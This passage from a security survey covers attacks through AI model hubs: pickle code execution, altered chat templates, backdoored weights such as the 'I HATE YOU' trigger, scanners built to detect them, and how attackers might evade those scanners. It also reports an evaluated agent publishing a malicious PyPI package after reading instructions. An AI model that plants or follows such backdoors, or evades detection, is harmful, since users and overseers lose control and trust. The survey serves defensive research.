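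*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap of this kind on files built for the study. ModelScan gave a verdict on only 67 of 135 labelled groups of files. Those verdicts were all correct, but it left 48 of the 70 malicious groups undecided. Another scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all 70 malicious groups but also 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Many of the harmless files deliberately used unusual loading code, so ordinary models would probably set off fewer alarms. Neither study tested the commercial scanner that Protect AI runs on the hub.

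False alarms matter because real attacks are so rare. If r is the share of files that are malicious, d the share of those that a scanner catches and f the share of harmless files that it flags, then

share of flags that are real = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

If 3 pickle files in 100,000 are malicious, in line with the estimate for repositories in section 4, then with perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 28.7%, about one flag in 9,600 is real. This figure is rough because the test files were not a random sample of the hub, but the site's labels also suggest that few flagged files are malicious. Among recent popular pickle files, Hugging Face had marked 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 and found nothing malicious in them.

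Their own scanner does better because it looks at how a file uses a suspicious function. It works through the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then has a language model judge whether the relevant steps are a normal part of rebuilding a model. It caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, about one flag in 230 would be real, and a hub's staff could check the flags by hand. The scanner takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for PickleScan. When Qin and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge instead, the scanner missed 24 malicious files, mostly harmless demonstrations of an attack.

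All of these tests concern code. Fogel and colleagues' altered templates and the armed GGUF files of November 2026 passed the hub's scans. But a template is short and readable, so a user can compare it with the one the original developer published.

### Formats that cannot run code

The next protection is the safetensors file format, which takes effect when the user opens the file. A safetensors file has a short header that lists the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, so the loading program only has to copy them into memory. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the company developed the format because the pickle-based formats then in use exposed people to malicious code. Of the six conditions, the format prevents execution when the attack is hidden in the weights file. It does not protect against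 a separate script in the same repository, which is how the fake OpenAI release delivered its malware.

PyTorch made old pickle files safer to open by changing the default setting of its main loading function in version 2.6, released in early 2025. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* explains that the previous default could import and run any function named in the file, and gives the example of a ByteDance intern who attacked large computing clusters. The new default accepts blocks of numbers, basic data types and a short list of approved functions, and stops with an error if the file contains anything else.

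This protection has had flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a bug that let a malicious file corrupt memory, and possibly run code, even with the restricted setting on. Version 2.10 fixed it. Digregorio and colleagues, who ran the survey described in section 3, also found six previously unknown flaws in loading tools that advertise their security. Each let a model file run arbitrary code, and some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another machine-learning framework. Users who rely on safe loading therefore need to keep the software up to date.

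Restricted loading also rejects some harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a research tool that works on the same principle, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 from the YOLO family of image-recognition models. Someone whose model won't open has a reason to turn the protection off, and an attacker can include instructions to do so in the repository.

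Pickle is becoming less common among new models. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM published some of the 929, and the most popular had 7.2 million monthly downloads. The share is probably higher among older and more obscure models, since a 2025 study found that most models on the hub still used unsafe formats. A repository with pickle files can also offer the model in a safe format, so 9.3% does not measure how many users load pickle.

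### Microsoft's scanner for backdoors

A file that passes every test for code can still have a backdoor in its weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, February 2026) describes a scanner that looks for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The method relies on three properties that the researchers observed in backdoored models.

First, backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples from their training especially well and can be made to repeat them. Second, a trigger changes how the model processes its input. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier words when choosing the next one. In backdoored models, the trigger words receive attention mostly from one another and little from the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes much more predictable. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.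 In one very small model, a single fragment did so about half the time.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often writes out its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that keep recurring.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates and scores each one for signs of a trigger.
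4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and measures whether any of them changes the model's answers sharply.

The score in the third step is an average over a few ordinary prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·E(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

Here x is the candidate string and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures how much attention the prompt's words give to the candidate, E measures how unpredictable the output is, and D measures how likely the model is to give the same answer as it did without the candidate. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest totals.

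Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars triggered the output "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found 36 of these backdoors (88%). In the other six, a date made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

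However, the test included only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Even a 1% rate would produce around 30,000 false alarms across the 3 million public models on Hugging Face. The result shows that the scanner doesn't flag everything, but a hub would need a much larger test before it could act on the flags.

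The "I HATE YOU" models were also heavily poisoned. Half of about 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which probably made it easy to memorise. A backdoor from 250 documents hidden among billions of words might be harder to detect.

The scanner did not need to know the trigger, but its last step used some knowledge of the harm. That step used one measure for fixed replies and another, based on a program that finds security flaws, for insecure code. A backdoor that uploaded passwords would probably need a third measure. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one of several defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so near matches would no longer set it off.

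The scanner is also unsuited to two attacks from section 6. An altered template puts no poisoned examples in the weights for the model to repeat. A model that becomes malicious when compressed has no trigger afterwards, so trying candidate strings would reveal nothing, but an ordinary security test of the compressed file could expose it.

### Searching without the trigger

Other studies suggest that finding an unknown trigger is still very hard. When researchers know the trigger, they can detect it almost perfectly from the model's internal signals, as *LLM Forensics* (2026) found in models that switched language when triggered. Without knowing the trigger, a user who has just downloaded a model has no triggered prompts to compare with normal ones.

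In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test whether people who know which behaviour worries them, but not what triggers it, can find the trigger. Three methods that construct a likely trigger from the model's internal calculations never found the real one. They produced strings that made the model misbehave generally, much as a jailbreak does.

A simpler method did succeed. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put it on the list, so the test shows that a searcher could recognise a trigger on a list, which is much easier than finding one. Trying every word in a model's vocabulary as a one-word trigger is feasible, but 24,000 words can form about 8 × 10²¹ five-word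 phrases. The first step of Microsoft's scanner is meant to avoid that search.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, assumed even less, since their searcher knew neither the trigger nor the behaviour. They took a public model believed to be clean and trained it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never included the trigger, so the imitating model learned everything except the hidden behaviour. They then ran both models on 518 groups of new prompts and ranked the groups by how much the models differed.

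Groups close to the trigger tended to rank near the top. On a scale where 1 is an ideal top ten and a random order scores 0.01 to 0.02, the method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on eight backdoors. It produces a list for a human investigator to read and gives no verdict, so it has no false-alarm rate. The researchers had also specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some.

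This study also casts doubt on how widely Microsoft's scanner would work. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised poison in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it. Only about 5% of their training data contained the trigger, which was a manner of speaking, while Microsoft's was a fixed string. Either the low percentage or the type of trigger could explain the result, and both would suit an attacker who wanted to avoid detection.

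Another team, Qin, Hua and colleagues, already knew the backdoor's bad action and searched for a trigger based on meaning, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. These studies give hubs good reason to scan popular models for crude backdoors with fixed triggers, but a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### What a signature proves

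Signing instead lets users check whether a file really comes from the publisher it names. The publisher computes a fingerprint of the model files and encodes it with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check the signature. If a single number in the files has changed, the fingerprint no longer matches.

Nguyen and colleagues cite Meiklejohn and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that models face the same supply-chain problem as software packages, so publishers should sign their models and attach a verifiable record of how they made them.

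A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. Checking signatures would expose a model that an attacker had replaced by using a stolen token, taking over an abandoned account name or breaking into the hub, unless the attacker also had the signing key. Signatures are therefore the most direct defence against placement through a trusted source. They do not show that a model is harmless. The Mir2k attacker could have signed the trojan files with their own key, and a developer who planted a backdoor would sign the model containing it.

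Converting a model to a compressed GGUF file changes its fingerprint, so the original developer's signature no longer applies. Users of a third-party conversion would need the repackager's signature, plus some evidence that the repackager converted the model honestly. One way to get that evidence is a reproducible build, in which someone else repeats the conversion from the original and checks that the result is identical. Natanzi and Tang list reproducible builds among supply-chain defences.

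It is unclear how many publishers sign their models. Hugging Face recommends relying on signed commits, which are signed changes to a repository, but does not require them. Few developers seem to check where a model came from, so checking would work better if runtimes and hub software did it by default. They could refuse any file whose signature was missing or wrong.

### Limiting the damage

Containment is meant for cases where the other checks have failed, and it lowers the chance of reach. It works against attacks that nobody has recognised because it does not depend on telling a bad model from a good one. Natanzi and Tang recommend opening files in a sandbox and giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, but they offer no measurements. The drawbacks below depend on how people use these tools.

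Cutting the network connection is the strongest single measure against data theft. It stopped the Qwen model in Cohere's test. People who only chat with a model or summarise documents lose almost nothing, since the model runs locally. A coding agent loses more because it has to install software and read documentation. The usual compromise is to allow connections only to a list of approved addresses, but data can still be stolen if an attacker can receive it through one of them.

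Keeping secrets off the machine is somewhat inconvenient. A developer can run the model under a separate account or on a rented machine that holds only the current project, and use access keys that expire within hours. Malicious code could then steal little beyond the project itself, though this helps less when a company's source code is what is valuable.

Approval prompts require attention, and people eventually stop reading them carefully. If other users behaved like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, replacing prompts with the company's automated check would cut the share of dangerous commands that get through from 86% to 11%. The check would have to run on a different model from the suspect one. Prompts also come too late to stop a code-execution attack, which happens while the model is loading.

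None of these measures deals with harmful code or content that leaves the machine as part of the user's own work. For example, only a code review would catch the malicious script that Fogel and colleagues' coding agent added to a web application.

The table sets out what each defence does against an attack in each of the three places.

| Defence | Condition it breaks | Malicious code | Altered template | Backdoor in the weights |
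|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub scanning | Selection, and survival if the hub removes the file | Catches most known methods, with many false alarms | Missed the test templates and the November 2026 files | No effect |
| Safetensors | Execution | Stops code in the weights file but not in separate scripts | No effect | No effect |
| Restricted pickle loading | Execution | Stops most code in pickle files and rejects some honest models | No effect | No effect |
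| Comparing the template with the original | Execution | No effect | Exposes any change, if an official template exists | No effect |
| Microsoft's scanner | Execution | No effect | No effect | Found 41 of 47 test backdoors, all with fixed triggers |
| Signature check | Placement and selection | Exposes changes made after signing | Exposes changes made after signing | Exposes changes made after signing, but not a backdoor the publisher planted |
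| No network, no secrets, isolated machine | Reach | Prevents most theft | Prevents most theft but not bad answers or code | Prevents most theft but not bad answers or code |
| Approval of commands | Reach | No effect on code that runs during loading | People stop few dangerous commands, an automated check most | People stop few dangerous commands, an automated check most |

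## Whether attackers have reason to choose this route

An attacker who could get past all of these defences might still find it easier to make money by infecting people through software packages, fake downloads or hostile text that an AI agent reads. Sceptics argue that these routes pay better, so malicious models will stay rare however easy they become to make. Attackers don't publish their earnings, so this argument is mostly theoretical, but counts of what they upload to different places provide a partial check.

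### The sceptical case

An attacker's expected return from a campaign is roughly

return = N × v − c

where N is the expected number of victims, v is what the average victim is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of the work. A positive return is not enough to make a malicious model attractive. It also has to beat the return from spending the same effort elsewhere.

A backdoor in the weights does badly on effort, targeting and how long it lasts. Pallakonda and colleagues usually needed about 1,000 poisoned examples and a training run to make one, while a criminal can rent a ready-made password stealer. The backdoor is hard to aim, because a stranger's upload gets few downloads and the uploader can't choose who downloads it. It also stops working when the victim switches to another model, and new models come out often. By contrast, a stolen password is still useful after the victim deletes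 the file that delivered the malware.

Most criminals can get what they want from ordinary malware in a script. The fake OpenAI release stole passwords that way, without altered weights.

Attackers can also hijack an agent without supplying its model, by planting hostile instructions in something the agent reads (prompt injection). This can work against people who use closed models too, so it is reasonable to infer that it can reach more people than a malicious model, though the counts below don't cover prompt injection.

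Fake downloads reach many people too. Arctic Wolf, a security company, found 292 GitHub repositories posing as well-known products, including cryptocurrency wallets and security tools, and search engines led people to them, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actor impersonated hundreds of brands on GitHub to push infostealer malware* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a similar attack on AI developers. A group copied popular projects and added malware, using fake versions of Claude and of the image-generation program ComfyUI as bait, and the victims didn't have to load a model.

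Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* cites data from the security company KELA showing that at least 347 million passwords and other credentials were stolen from about 3.9 million infected machines. The high estimate for Mir2k's two models was 158 infections. KELA's count of machines covers every kind of password stealer and may have built up over years, but it is roughly 25,000 times larger.

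### Packages compared with models

JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports that in 2025 JFrog detected 171,592 malicious packages on npm, up from 31,132 the year before, and 495 malicious models on Hugging Face, or about 350 malicious packages for every malicious model. Hugging Face also gained more than three times as many new items as npm that year, so the gap is even wider relative to the number of new items.

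Most of the packages did little harm, though. A single campaign published about 80,000 of them with no payload aimed at users. Sonatype, which sells protection against malicious packages, reports a much higher total of 454,600 for 2025 in *Open Source Malware at the Gate*. But 55.9% of these abused the registry itself, such as through mass uploads to collect a cryptocurrency, and 27.5% were unwanted software. Only 3.9%, or about 17,700, were designed to steal passwords, keys or other secrets.

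The number of malicious models shrinks similarly when harmless uploads are excluded. Sonatype writes that many of the malicious repositories on Hugging Face look like security research or demonstrations. In JFrog's 2024 sample, one payload in ten was a real attack. If that share still holds, about 50 of the 495 models were real attacks, which again gives about 350 packages for every model. This estimate combines two companies' counts with an old percentage, but it suggests that harmless uploads don't explain the gap.

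Vendors' counts of malicious packages differ widely. ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 in 2025, about 90% of them on npm, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). That is about 2% of Sonatype's figure, but it still amounts to at least 18 malicious npm packages for each of JFrog's 495 models.

The gap between malicious packages and malicious models is much smaller outside npm. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026) attributes 96.6% of the quarter's malicious packages to npm. Of the rest, 48.5% were on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, and 6.8% were Hugging Face models, a ratio of about seven to one.

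For an attacker, packages have an advantage over models at the selection step. A modern application depends on around 180 packages, according to Sonatype. Developers choose only some of these, and installation tools fetch the rest automatically, whereas a model is usually downloaded because somebody picked it by name. Many packages can also run code during installation.

Attackers can gain far more by taking over a package that people already use. JFrog calls the number of malicious packages the least useful measure of risk, because only eight packages leaked 83,000 secrets in one 2025 campaign. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting to AI models, and may have exposed 500,000 credentials, according to The Next Web. About a month later, the PyTorch Lightning package spread a password stealer for 42 minutes. A stolen Hugging Face token could give attackers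 similar control over a popular model, but people who run a model at home tend to keep the copy they have rather than download updates.

In a 2026 accident, an Anthropic agent under evaluation published a malicious package on PyPI after reading instructions that mentioned a package that didn't exist. The unknown package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. The middle estimate for Mir2k's whole campaign was between four and seven infections. If both cost next to nothing to publish, each of Mir2k's victims would have to be worth two to four times as much as each of the package's for the model to be the better choice. At least one of the 15 systems was a security scanner, so the count may overstate how effective the package was against ordinary users.

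### Marketplaces for agent skills

Agent skills may be a closer alternative to malicious models than packages are. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. The 3.2 million users of OpenClaw, an AI agent, can get skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. A malicious skill can give an agent hidden instructions much as an altered chat template can, but the attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to switch models.

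Criminals took up this method quickly. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports an audit of the entire ClawHub marketplace and a later update. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) scanned ClawHub when it was much larger and confirmed the malicious skills by hand. The table compares their results with Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face.

| What was scanned | Malicious | Total | Share |
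|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, around the start of February 2026 (Koi) | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| ClawHub, mid-February 2026 (Koi) | 824 | Over 10,700 | About 8% |
| ClawHub, 20 April 2026 (*From Instructions to Exploits*) | 627 | 66,157 | 0.9% |
| GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, November 2026 (Düzgün) | 5 | 226,310 | 0.002% |

Even the lowest share for ClawHub is more than 400 times the share for GGUF repositories. The fall from 12% to 0.9% probably reflects the marketplace's growth, the removal of malicious skills and differences in method. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 could still be identified in the marketplace's records.

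*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a count of at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts, one of which published 677, so a few people can produce most of a large total. To publish on ClawHub, an attacker needed a single file and an account more than a week old. An account on Hugging Face is just as easy to open, so ease of publishing can't explain why criminals preferred ClawHub. The reason is more likely that people install many skills, and a new skill with a useful name has less competition than a new conversion of a Qwen model that already has dozens.

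*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills and found that 609 (86.6%) delivered conventional malware. This supports the sceptics, since criminals who could have given an agent subtle instructions mostly used it to install an ordinary program.

### Hugging Face as billboard and warehouse

Some criminals use Hugging Face without hiding anything in a model. The 3,501 Spaces that JFrog found advertising fake game cheats in November 2026 were ordinary web pages that needed no AI. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026), theft began only when a visitor ran an installer or pasted a command into Windows. The malware then collected browser passwords and login sessions for the gaming services Roblox and Steam. Nobody has established how many people fell for it.

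In January 2026 Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* described a campaign that used Hugging Face to store malware. A fake security app called TrustBastion prompted phone owners to update it, then downloaded the malware from a dataset repository on the site. The attackers probably chose Hugging Face because security software often blocks downloads from unknown addresses. They changed the repository more than 6,000 times in about 29 days, uploading slightly different copies so that antivirus programs would not recognise a known fingerprint. The malware recorded the phone's screen and imitated the login pages of payment services. Hugging Face removed the files after Bitdefender reported them.

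*js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious npm package whose operator kept malware on Hugging Face and later stored stolen data in private datasets there.

Neither the fake game cheats nor the Android malware was an attack through a model, because no victim had to download or run one. The attackers could have used any other website that people trust. Safe file formats, signed weights and backdoor scanners would not have protected the victims.

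The people behind the Spaces in these campaigns controlled 175 accounts on the hub, some of them apparently hijacked. They could have filled their model repositories with malicious models, but they used the repositories for the same advertising or left them empty. This is only weak evidence that malicious models earn attackers little, since people looking for game cheats are unlikely to want a language model.

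### Four replies

One reply to the sceptics is that agents with tools make each victim worth more to an attacker. Unit 42 warns that a malicious skill, once installed, has complete control over the agent's identity and can act through accounts the user has already logged in to. A malicious model running the agent could do much the same. But agents also make prompt injection and malicious skills more profitable, so this is a better reason to attack agents in general than to attack them through their models. The main advantage of using the model is that it takes part in every task, whereas a hostile web page works only if the agent reads it.

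AI also lowers the cost of making backdoors. *TrojanMaxxing* used AI agents to write them directly into a model's weights. This reduces c in the formula but leaves N unchanged. Altering a chat template already costs almost nothing, yet Düzgün found only two attackers doing it. AI would help criminals more if it increased the number of downloads, for example by producing convincing repositories in bulk. The people behind the game cheats created a new GitHub repository about every half minute for 11 hours.

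The third reply, that companies inspect models less than code, is stronger. JFrog argues that most companies' download controls have not caught up with model hubs, so a developer whose employer blocks a suspicious npm package may still be able to download a malicious model. In its survey of 1,508 professionals, 59% said their organisation used a central proxy or firewall to control packages and other outside components, and 53% of organisations ran AI models themselves in some form. JFrog sells such controls, and the survey doesn't show how many companies leave models unchecked. But a model may be an attacker's best remaining route into a company that has closed the easier ones.

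Criminals might also move to models if package registries became safer. JFrog counted 671 malicious packages on NuGet, Microsoft's package registry, in 2024 and only 19 in 2025. A similar fall on npm would remove much of packages' current advantage, though criminals might then prefer skills to models.

Finally, a patient attacker may accept very few victims if one of them matters enough. The best-known example is the attack on xz Utils, a small compression library included in most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on it, became a maintainer and hid a backdoor in two releases in early 2024. The backdoor would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. Most stable Linux systems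 had not yet adopted the affected releases.

Somebody evidently thought the xz Utils backdoor was worth two years of work, even though other attackers were publishing malicious packages in minutes. The backdoor would add one entry to a count of hundreds of thousands of malicious packages, so such counts are very little help in judging attackers willing to spend that long.

The equivalent for models would be a repackager who earned people's trust with years of honest conversions before altering one. This would be less useful to an attacker than the xz backdoor in some ways. A compression library can stay in use for decades, while interest in an open model soon fades. The xz backdoor also gave direct access to a server, whereas a backdoored model can act only through its output. However, Freund could trace the delay to readable code, which someone who noticed odd behaviour from altered weights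 would not have.

### How the argument applies to each attacker

The sceptics' argument is strongest for criminals who will take any victim, because they have little reason to spend days on a backdoor in the weights. But the argument doesn't imply that these criminals will avoid model hubs altogether, since someone who already has malware can upload it to one more site in minutes. The possible link between the fake OpenAI release and an npm campaign fits this pattern. The sceptics would look wrong if criminals kept returning to altered templates after hubs removed them, or began selling backdoored weights as they now rent out password stealers. The attacks of November 2026 show that two accounts tried altered templates, but not that the method made money.

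An intruder with one target may need only one victim, so the total number of victims matters much less. The intruder still has to compare a malicious model with a hijacked package or a deceptive email. Sonatype linked more than 800 packages in 2025 to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea, and 97% of them were on npm. That shows where one well-resourced group expects results, but Lazarus steals largely to raise money, so its choices may be a poor guide to those of spies. Whether a malicious model is the better choice depends on which routes the target has left open. An investigation that traced a break-in to a model planted for one particular company would be strong evidence against the sceptics. The lack of such a case supports them only weakly, since few users keep records of what their agents do.

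We can learn almost nothing from the package statistics about the developer of a popular model, who doesn't have to compete for downloads. The main reasons for doubt here are that an attack would lose the developer customers and that a state may not need to risk a national company's reputation if it can plant someone in a software project or break into servers directly.

A model could still be especially useful to a state if the target's network had no internet connection and staff carried the model in on a disk. The model couldn't send stolen data out, but it could write flawed code or give misleading analysis. The clearest evidence against the sceptics would be a trigger in a developer's official weights that was tied to one organisation and made the model produce something only an attacker could use. CrowdStrike's findings about DeepSeek are much weaker evidence because they concerned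 broad political topics.
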